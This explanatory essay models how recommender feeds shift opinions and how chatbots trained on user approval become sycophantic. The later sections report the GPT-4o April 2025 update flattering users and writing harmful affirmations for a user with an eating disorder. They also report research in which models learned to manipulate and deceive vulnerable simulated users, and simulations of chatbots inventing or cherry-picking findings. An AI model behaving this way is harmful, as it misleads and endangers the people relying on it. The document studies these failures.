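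The click rate rises because the app shows Ana more of what she already agrees with and because she comes to agree with it more. If 90% of the items were in favour but her opinion stayed at 0.1, she would click on 54% of them. So of the 20 percentage points the app gains with 10% exploration, 4 come from matching her opinion and 16 come from changing it. No step in the app's rule was designed to change her opinion.

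Luck partly determines which side dominates the feed. Once the feed has settled, Ana clicks on a proportion (1 + opinion) ÷ 2 of the items in favour and (1 − opinion) ÷ 2 of those against. The difference between these proportions equals her opinion, so items in favour keep their lead if they can hold her opinion above zero, and items against keep theirs if they can hold it below. With Ana's weights and 10% exploration, either side can come to dominate the feed of anyone whose opinion starts between −0.8 and 0.8. Ana began mildly in favour but could end up at −0.3.

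Without exploration, the first two items can determine which side the app shows Ana from then on. If she clicks on the item against the plan and skips the one in favour, the app never shows her another item in favour. By a rough calculation, this happens one time in six. Exploration gives the app a chance to recover. In one of Rossi and colleagues' simulations, the feed showed mostly negative items at first and later switched to positive ones.

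In 1,000 simulations for each of a range of starting opinions, most readers ended with a more extreme opinion than they had at the start.

### Influence without visible listening

Ana has a lot of influence over the app because her clicks determine what it shows, but she doesn't use that influence on purpose. She opens a story because the headline interests her, and her click makes the app more likely to show her stories from the same side. Skipping a story also affects what the app shows her.

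The students in the dot-location experiments saw their partner give up part of his own estimate, and gave his estimates slightly more weight in return. The app has no first estimate that Ana could compare with a second one, so she never sees a concession that she could return. In the model, each item has a weight of 0.1 whether or not the app adapts to her.

The app instead gains influence by selecting what Ana sees. A balanced feed pulls her opinion in both directions, and the pulls mostly cancel out. A feed that has learned from her clicks repeatedly applies the same small pull in the same direction, which moves her opinion by 0.4 or 0.5 compared with balanced news. A machine can therefore gain influence by adapting to someone who feels no wish to reciprocate.

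A partner who listens also moves towards the other person's opinion, which reduces his influence on where the two of them end up. The app adapts to Ana only by showing her items from her side. Those items all have the value 1, while her opinion is 0.2, so even items on her side pull her outwards.

This follows from two assumptions, that there are only two kinds of item and that a reader who leans towards one side is always more likely to click on a more extreme item from that side. If Ana preferred items close to her own opinion, and the app had some, it would learn to show her items near 0.2 and her opinion would hardly move.

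The model also does not show whether the plan is good. Balanced news is a useful baseline for measuring the app's effect, but a reader who ends up near the middle is better informed only if the truth is also near the middle.

### More kinds of content and more users

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) allows more than two kinds of item. It simulates 500 users of a TikTok-like video feed over 1,000 rounds. In each round, the recommender shows every user one video. The user can like it, dislike it or do neither, and watches more of it if it is on their side, especially when both the video and the user's opinion are extreme. The recommender scores each kind of video by how much the user has liked and watched it and how popular it has recently been with all users, then favours the kinds with high scores.

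When videos took one of two stances, −1 or 1, users liked and watched more than 90% of what they saw, and their opinions moved to the two ends of the scale. This is Rossi and colleagues' result for a whole population. When a third, neutral stance was added, the neutral videos went viral and opinions gathered around the middle instead. Polarisation also fell with up to nine stances, most clearly when one was exactly neutral. With eleven or more, users mostly got videos close to their own opinions, which changed little.

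A recommender that learns from reactions can still make opinions more extreme when plenty of moderate content is available, because the watch-time rule rewards extreme videos. In another set of simulations with 21 stances, Davidson and Ye made the recommender favour the highest-scoring videos more strongly. Populations that started mostly neutral then became about 34% more spread out, and their average squared opinion, a measure of extremity, rose by about 69%. Populations that were already polarised became slightly less so.

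Opinions polarised when the recommender gave more weight to a user's own history than to what was popular. When popularity had more than half the weight, one video usually went viral, and everyone's opinions moved towards it. That video was usually neutral, so this reduced polarisation, but a viral video with a stance would draw people towards that stance. Users in this model don't talk to each other, so popularity is the only connection between them.

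Another question is whether a survey would notice what a recommender does. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, gave each user a recommender that could show items with any stance. It repeats the item that has earned the best reaction so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals. If it never tries a new one, each user's opinion settles at

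η × first opinion + (1 − η) × first item, where η = α ÷ (1 − β)

Suppose that first opinions and first items both have a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The population's final opinions then have a standard deviation of

σ × √(η² + (1 − η)²)

while the typical individual moves by √2 × (1 − η) × σ. With η at 0.1, the population's spread shrinks by only 9%, but the typical person moves by 1.27 standard deviations. Many people have swapped places, and a survey that asked only how many people held each opinion would find very little change.

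In this example, though, the recommender learns nothing. It repeats its first random item no matter how the user reacts, so the swapping comes from the random start. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that kept trying new items. They found a similar mismatch when people had little attachment to their first opinions, but the mismatch faded as that attachment grew. They scaled each kind of change to its own maximum, so these results show where individuals and the population diverge, but not how large the difference is.

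### Users who hold back their clicks

A person who knows that an app learns from clicks can decide to click less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models such users. In the model, an item changes someone's opinion only if they click on it. If they skip it, they drift back towards their original opinion.

Rossi and colleagues assumed instead that the headline is enough to influence a reader. They call this assumption cautious, because people influenced only by what they choose to read would take in an even more one-sided selection. That is true of balanced news, where Ana would settle at about 0.2 instead of 0.1. But skipped items would then have no effect, and in a feed without exploration she would end at about 0.54 instead of 0.6. By this rough calculation, the recommender's own effect would be about 0.34 instead of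 0.5, so assuming that headlines are enough makes the recommender look more influential.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare three ways of using a platform that always recommends the same item. Suppose a user starts completely against a plan, at −1, and the platform keeps showing an item completely in favour. With the weights in the paper's simulations, 0.25 on the first opinion and 0.2 on the current one, a user who always clicks ends up at about 0.38, mildly in favour. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1. A third user checks from time to time how far their opinion has moved and clicks less only if the change exceeds a limit they have chosen. This user can keep clicking occasionally and stay near −1.

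Users who hold back from clicking miss content they would enjoy. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score each user by the enjoyment they get minus a penalty for how far their opinion has moved. If every click is equally enjoyable, and enjoyment and the penalty count equally, a user who always clicks scores about −0.19 in this example and one who gives up the platform scores 0. The user who cut back only when necessary did best in the simulations. The platform earned most from the user who always clicked.

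This would be hard in practice, because people would have to remember what they used to think and notice a gradual change. If headlines alone can influence them, refusing to click would change the feed without protecting them from what is already in it. The proofs also assume that the platform keeps showing the same item, so they don't cover a recommender that responds to the user's restraint. When Mollabagher and Naghizadeh let the recommender try new items in simulations, the opinions of users who still clicked shifted suddenly after each new item.

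*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a social network, so that each person's opinion also moves towards the opinions of people they know. It assumes that a person's first opinion influences them at least as strongly as these people do, which makes it easier for users to return to their old view by clicking less. If a person's friends use the same platform and have already changed their minds, their influence might lead the person away from the old view.

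### Experiments on live feeds

If Rossi and colleagues are right, a feed that learns from clicks should hold attention and push each person further towards the side they already favour. A platform could test this cleanly by giving everyone the same ranking system and supply of posts, but not using new clicks from a randomly chosen half of users. Any difference in opinions between the two halves would then come from the feed's learning. The large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed other things at the same time.

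Around the 2020 US election, researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

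*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* found no significant effect over three months on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party), polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The study was one of several experiments from the same project, another of which removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, as described in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

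The result's apparent contradiction with the model may arise because the experiment only took the algorithm away from people who had been using it. If the feed had already changed their opinions, three months without it may not have changed them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could check this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

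Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among users who had been on the chronological feed. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004). For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively.

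Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The estimate was a further 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which could easily be chance. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been about 0.12 in the opposite direction. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the difference between these two values is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004).

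Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds, which show only posts from accounts they follow, would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off didn't lead people to unfollow accounts.

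Rossi and colleagues' model leaves this out. In the model, Ana's opinion starts to return as soon as the news becomes balanced, and with her weights it moves halfway back after about three items. On X, the accounts a user follows keep shaping the feed after the algorithm is switched off. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could explain part of the contrast.

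Opinions moved in only one direction, which fits the model less well, because learning from each user's clicks should make liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views barely changed.

The feed seems to do more than match posts to each user. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. A recommender that relied only on a Democrat's own clicks would probably have lowered that share. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so general popularity may have strongly influenced the selection. However, the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side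 more strongly than those from the other side, as a system that learns from clicks would.

The algorithm learns from the user, but it also responds to popularity, adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and applies the company's other rules. Comparing two feeds can't separate the effects of these causes. Average effects would also hide individual changes that cancel out, as in Lanzetti and colleagues' example.

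Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the other party. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model marked posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved those posts further down for some people, added more of them for others and left control groups' feeds unchanged.

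The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, with changed feeds on the last seven. A total of 1,256 people completed it. People who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (p = 0.035). Those who saw about 23% more felt 2.48 degrees colder (p = 0.036). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. Their final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

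This shows that what a feed contains can change how people feel, which supports one half of the loop. It doesn't test the other half, because the participants' clicks had no effect on which posts the extension moved. X's own algorithm kept running underneath in every group.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that feeds built for engagement probably already promote hostile posts. Their data only partly support this. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A recommender that learned from these reactions would show more political posts, including some hostile ones, but it would not favor hostile political posts over moderate ones.

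These experiments make it likely that feeds can change attitudes and that some changes outlast the algorithm, but they don't show how much of this comes from a feed learning from its user's feedback. They also don't show that beliefs became more or less accurate, although the Meta study did measure political knowledge and found no significant change. On X, the algorithm cut posts from news organisations by 58% and increased those from political activists by 27%. This probably makes people less well informed, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't test that.

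### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy in Rossi and colleagues' model is more randomness. It works, but the first increases lose the platform many clicks. An app that starts with no exploration would have to show Ana the less-clicked side a quarter of the time to halve its effect on her opinion. Its click rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.59, a loss of about 70% of the clicks it had gained over balanced news. The loss is this large because most of those extra clicks came from changing her opinion.

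Ana moves a little towards every item, whichever side it is on, but real users may not. Piccardi and colleagues point out that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarisation in some field experiments and increased it in others. If opposing items repel people, a more random feed could get fewer clicks and still leave opinions more extreme.

A chronological feed removes personal ranking. On Facebook and Instagram, it led users to spend much less time on the platforms and exposed them to more untrustworthy content, without measurably improving their attitudes. On X, it didn't reverse the change in opinion linked to the algorithm. People who want to undo the algorithm's influence might also need to review the accounts they follow.

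Platforms could instead penalise their recommenders for changing users' opinions. Suppose Ana's app chooses its mix of items to maximise

click rate − c × (Ana's opinion − 0.1)²

where 0.1 is the opinion she would have with balanced news and c is the weight of the penalty. If items in favour dominate, the model gives these results:

| Penalty weight c | Items against the plan | Ana's opinion | Click rate |
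|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.51 |

A light penalty has no effect, and a slightly heavier one removes most of the app's influence along with most of its extra clicks. This happens because the clicks gained from changing Ana's opinion and the penalty for changing it grow at nearly the same rate. The numbers are specific to this example, but they suggest that a platform could easily set such a penalty too low to have any effect.

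The platform would also have to decide what counts as a change. If it measured the distance from Ana's first opinion, 0.2, a penalty weight of 2 would let her opinion settle at 0.35 instead of 0.15. Neither baseline is obviously right. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a recommender that kept everyone at their first opinion would stop them learning from the news.

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that balances clicks against a related penalty, which applies to opinions outside a chosen band around the middle. The recommender has only click data, which it uses to estimate each user's opinion and how opinions across the social network respond to its recommendations. It then adjusts every recommendation slightly in the direction that should improve the balance between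 clicks and moderation. In simulations, this greatly reduced polarisation and kept engagement high.

But this penalty applies to extreme opinions whether or not the recommender caused them. If Ana had been at 0.9 before she opened the app, the recommender could reduce the penalty by moving her towards the middle. This would still influence her beliefs, now on purpose, and would make them more accurate only if the moderate view were correct. To do this well, the platform would also need to estimate its users' political opinions, which many of them might not want.

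*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines recommenders that choose the best possible input for a model of opinions in a network. If this optimization problem no longer meets a certain positivity condition, the best recommendation may not exist, and a recommender that is optimal by its own measure may not keep opinions stable.

Moving hostile posts down the feed avoids some of these difficulties, because the platform doesn't need to know anyone's opinion. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement and argue that any effect would be small, but their estimates don't rule out a larger one. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they were real, the like rate would fall by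 about a sixth and the reshare rate by more than a third. Someone would also have to decide which posts count as hostile. In this experiment, the researchers and a language model decided for everyone.

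## An AI adviser trained on users' approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can learn from what people say they like, much as a news app learns from what they click. ChatGPT collects this feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI used those ratings as an extra training signal for an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

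OpenAI explained what happened in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Both are the company's own account, and it gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### The release and the withdrawal

The update reached users on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them. The request contained no factual error for ChatGPT to agree with, so a test that only counted wrong answers would have missed this reply.

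By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### How approval turns into agreement

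OpenAI first trains an updated model on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Suppose the chatbot estimates that Ana's suitcase weighs 22 kilograms, and she says it feels like 18. Her remark warrants lowering the estimate only to 21.2, but the chatbot could instead lower it to 18.5. She has no scales to check either number, and she is slightly more likely to press thumbs-up for the one that agrees with her. If many users do the same, a reward model that predicts their ratings will score agreement a little higher, and training will then make the chatbot agree more. OpenAI hasn't described exactly how it turned users' ratings into a reward, but a reward model is the usual way.

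A thumbs-up also contains less information than a choice between two replies, because Ana rates a single reply and never sees a franker one she might have preferred.

Other reward signals can hold this tendency back, so the outcome depends on how much weight each one has. As an illustration, let e be the number of kilograms the chatbot moves towards Ana beyond what the evidence warrants. An accuracy signal gives a score of −e² and an approval signal gives 2e. If approval has the weight w, training looks for the reply with the highest value of

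w × 2e − (1 − w) × e²

which is at

e = w ÷ (1 − w)

With a weight of 0.1 on approval, the chatbot moves 0.11 kilograms too far. Suppose developers plan three changes that each raise the weight by 0.15. Any one alone would increase the excess by 0.22, to 0.33 kilograms, so the developers might expect all three to bring it to about 0.78. But together they raise the weight to 0.55 and the excess to 1.22 kilograms.

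OpenAI's explanation is similar, though it published no formula. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

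OpenAI's first statement had emphasized only short-term feedback. The later explanation is more detailed but more tentative, since the company called it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report results from training the same model without the thumbs data, which would be the most direct way to find out how much that data contributed.

Researchers already knew of this risk. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the human preference data developers use to train models contain biases that lead the models to agree with users (recounted in Wang, Li and colleagues, *When Truth Is Overridden*, 2025). In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to target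 them while behaving properly with the rest.

That second result matters because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from all users. A model trained on these pooled ratings can infer from a conversation what kind of reply that user is likely to reward. It could therefore treat a small group badly while its average ratings and ordinary test results still looked fine.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2026 that a small bias can grow during training. Users' approval can therefore change a model noticeably even if it favours agreement only slightly and only on some subjects.

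### Why testing didn't stop the release

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

The company also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the comparison relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings in training would be expected to get them in the test too, so the company couldn't tell from good ratings whether training the model to get them had caused a problem.

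Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None identified sycophancy as the reason, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update pleased its test users but drew complaints soon after release, and the reason isn't clear. The critics may have been different people from those who pressed thumbs-up. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but realise, after getting one for every idea, that the compliments mean nothing. Similarly, people who worked with the robot iCub rated its accuracy lower, compared with their own, when it yielded often. People can therefore approve of each reply a machine gives and still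 come to think less of it as an adviser.

### How often models adopt a user's mistake

Wang and colleagues measured how much a user's opinion alone can influence a model's answers. They gave seven small open models four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the three wrong answers, chosen at random. The models picked that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

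Some of that agreement is coincidence. A model that ignored the user would still pick the same wrong answer with a probability of

(1 − its accuracy) ÷ 3

which is about 13% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 25% for one that is guessing. The opinion must still account for most of the agreement. But a weak model may have good reason to follow the user, since it has no way of knowing that this user is always wrong. Under the reliability rule, a model that would otherwise guess should take almost any hint.

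The models did not follow that rule in other respects, though. An expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's, but when Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, no model's rate of agreement changed by more than 4.4%. Changing who held the opinion had a larger effect. Models agreed 13.6% more on average when it was the user's than when the prompt attributed it to somebody else. This preference for the user's own opinion, which also appeared in *BASIL*, is hard to justify as a use of evidence.

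To see where the user's opinion takes effect, the researchers looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they estimated which answer it would give if it stopped after each one. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to favor the correct answer in the middle and later layers. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never strongly favored the correct answer, and from about layer 19 it favored the user's. So the model doesn't appear to settle on the correct answer first and then switch to the user's.

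They then copied the model's internal state from a run without a user opinion into a run with one, which reduced agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse swap produced agreement in a run without an opinion. They made both swaps at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly complete, so the results reveal little about how the opinion changed it.

These models are much smaller and older than those most people use now. The two Claude models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 gave more weight to a source with better credentials, unlike the seven small models. But Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions nearly four times as often as Opus 5. This gap between two models from the same company suggests that newer models aren't automatically less deferential.

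### Human advisers also bend towards the person they advise

People who give advice have an interest in approval too. In four studies with 346 participants, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Do we advise as one likes?*) tested whether this interest changes the advice people give. Each participant advised a client on whether the true price of a property was higher or lower than the price shown, and how much to bet on it, from 1 to 60. Participants believed the client was another participant, but a program produced the client's opinions.

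In the first study, 73 people gave advice on 66 properties. They then saw the same properties again, usually with the client's opinion, and could change their advice. The program made the client disagree with half of their original judgements. The share of advice that matched the client's opinion rose from 50% to about 65%, by a rough calculation from the published coefficients. Luo and colleagues call this shift alignment bias.

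In that study, the client's rating of the advice determined the adviser's bonus, so advisers had a financial reason to please. In the second study, 62 other people earned a bonus for accuracy instead, and agreement still rose to about 62%. If the two groups are comparable, paying for accuracy removed only a small part of the effect.

Advisers shifted towards clients who were wrong, though less strongly than towards those who were right. Luo and colleagues treat this as a sign of conformity, but it is weak evidence. The advisers knew little about property prices and didn't know which opinions were wrong, so someone trying to be accurate would also have moved towards some mistaken ones.

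The better evidence comes from a third round in the second study. Participants advised on the same properties again without seeing any opinions, and learned that their advice would go either to the same client or to a new one. If the first client had persuaded them, changing the client should have made no difference. But the odds of keeping their changed advice were about 40% lower for participants with a new client (p = 0.01), so part of the agreement was aimed at the client. Luo and colleagues write in a summary that the bias disappeared when the client changed. This overstates the result, because the bias only fell by more than it did with the same client.

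Advisers also adjusted to the client's appetite for risk. When the program hid the client's opinion, advisers in the first study recommended bets about 10 points lower than before for a cautious client and about 3 points higher for a bold one. This could be good advice, because how much to risk partly depends on what the client is comfortable with, unlike whether a house costs more than the price shown. Personalisation and sycophancy in a chatbot differ in the same way.

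Luo and colleagues think that people learn alignment bias from experience, because clients more often accept advice that matches what they already believe. To test this, they let 111 advisers in their third study see whether the client accepted each piece of advice. In one phase, the client accepted 70% of advice that agreed with him and 30% of advice that didn't. In another, the program reversed these rates. Advisers earned no money when the client accepted their advice.

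Advisers agreed less when the client preferred disagreement (p = 0.007), but the odds of agreeing fell by only about 17%. In a fourth study, with 100 people and a client who rejected most advice, the change wasn't significant (p = 0.16).

A reinforcement-learning model described the choices in both studies best. In this model, each acceptance or rejection changes the value an adviser attaches to agreeing or disagreeing:

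new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

where the outcome is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The learning rates weren't equal. Advisers learned more from an acceptance when they had agreed with the client than when they had disagreed, and less from a rejection. This would explain why they kept agreeing with a client who rewarded them for disagreeing.

The human advisers resemble a chatbot in training fairly closely, since approval makes both agree more often. But the advisers were already agreeable before the feedback began, and 66 rounds of it changed them only slightly. It is plausible that people first learned to be agreeable from clients, but the studies don't show it. A developer can also retrain a chatbot on a very large number of ratings, then release it to all its users in two days.

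Luo and colleagues also tested a reciprocity model, in which an adviser agrees more with a client who has just accepted advice. It predicted the advisers' choices much worse than a model with a constant lean towards the client. This is only weak evidence against reciprocity, because the reciprocity model becomes the constant-lean model when the response to acceptance is zero, so it should fit almost as well. The large gap may be due more to how the researchers built or fitted the model than to how the advisers behaved.

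### What OpenAI changed and what developers' rules now ask

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and user ratings are good, as had been the case in April. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

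OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. This should help when people eventually discover a mistake. Ana, for example, will be less satisfied with the chatbot once the airline weighs her suitcase. But many opinions are never tested this way, so users who are wrong may remain satisfied. OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities, which could help people who dislike flattery but wouldn't protect those who want it.

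In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The company revised the Spec that October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

OpenAI's new text says a model should not try to be faithful to users by simply telling them what they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as writing that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a user might react to relevant information or to more time to think, and it may raise points they have overlooked. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually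 decide as a decision they have already made.

The revision also adds a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains a strong default, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that they would like it. For example, Ana could ask for the best case for closing the town centre to cars, but the chatbot shouldn't take that side just because it remembers that she leans that way.

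In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to keep talking to it or rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest.

Such rules are clearer about what a model shouldn't aim for than about how much it should change its position when a user disagrees and might be right. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the new Spec, that many of its examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

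A written rule also works only if training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update in April 2025, and 林 reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new version of the Spec.

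## What an agreeable chatbot does to a perfectly rational user

Rules against sycophancy would matter less if sensible users could see through it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines how far good reasoning protects a user by simulating one who updates her beliefs without error.

Chandra and colleagues had in mind real cases of what they call delusional spiralling, in which people become confident of outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

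### One round of conversation

Suppose Ana wonders whether a vaccine is safe, and in fact it is. Each round of her conversation with the chatbot has four steps:

1. Ana voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks the vaccine is 70% likely to be safe, she says it is safe 70% of the time and voices a worry the rest of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two findings. Because the vaccine is safe, each finding has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If the vaccine were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
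3. The chatbot reports one finding.
4. Ana updates her belief.

The chatbot chooses its report using one of two strategies. The impartial strategy picks one of the two findings at random and reports it truthfully. The sycophantic strategy gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion Ana has just voiced, whether or not the report is true. The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. Neither strategy is designed to move Ana toward a particular view of vaccines.

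Ana updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An alarming finding has a probability of 0.6 if the vaccine is dangerous and 0.4 if it is safe, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, while a reassuring finding divides them by 1.5. One alarming finding and one reassuring finding cancel out, so the combined effect depends only on how many more she sees of one kind than the other.

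Ana starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1. If alarming messages outnumber reassuring ones by 11, her odds reach about 86 to 1. If they outnumber them by 12, her odds reach about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something false.

With an impartial chatbot, this takes a long run of bad luck. Sycophancy makes it much easier, because alarming messages become more common as Ana becomes more worried. If q is her current belief that the vaccine is dangerous, the chance that the next message is alarming is

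π × q + (1 − π) × 0.4

At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, the chance of an alarming message starts at 45%, so the replies at first move the user slightly towards the truth on average. Once she has received two more alarming messages than reassuring ones, her belief in danger reaches 69% and the chance of another alarming message rises to 55%. From then on, the replies will on average push her further from the truth.

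### How often a naive user becomes sure of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They counted the conversations in which the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Their naive user, who assumed that every reply was impartial, talked either to a chatbot that could invent findings or to one that could report only true findings but could choose which.

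The rate of false certainty rose with the sycophancy rate for both chatbots, and was already clearly above the impartial baseline at a rate of 0.1. With a chatbot that always flattered and could invent findings, it reached 50%. Most of the other results appear only in graphs, but a rough calculation from the model's rules gives these figures for the naive user:

| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot may invent findings | Chatbot reports only true findings |
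|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found much the same result. When the chatbot could invent findings and had a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users became falsely certain.

Some of this harm comes from the false information itself rather than from flattery. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that invented findings at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. When every reply is made up, the random chatbot leaves about 23% of naive users falsely certain, by a rough calculation, compared with 50% for the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot misleads more users because its errors follow the user's opinion and build on each other, whereas random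 errors partly cancel out.

### Why true statements can still mislead

Limiting the chatbot to true findings helps a lot in the simulation, but it can still choose which ones to share. When Ana voices a worry, a sycophantic chatbot can back it up unless both findings are reassuring. At least one is alarming 64% of the time, so she hears bad news more often than the 60% she would expect if the vaccine were dangerous. When she says the vaccine is safe, she hears bad news only if both findings are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

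Every report is accurate, and Ana draws the right conclusion from what she thinks is happening. Her mistake is to treat a selected finding as if the chatbot had picked it at random. She couldn't make this mistake if the chatbot always reported both findings, but a rule against saying anything false doesn't require it to do that.

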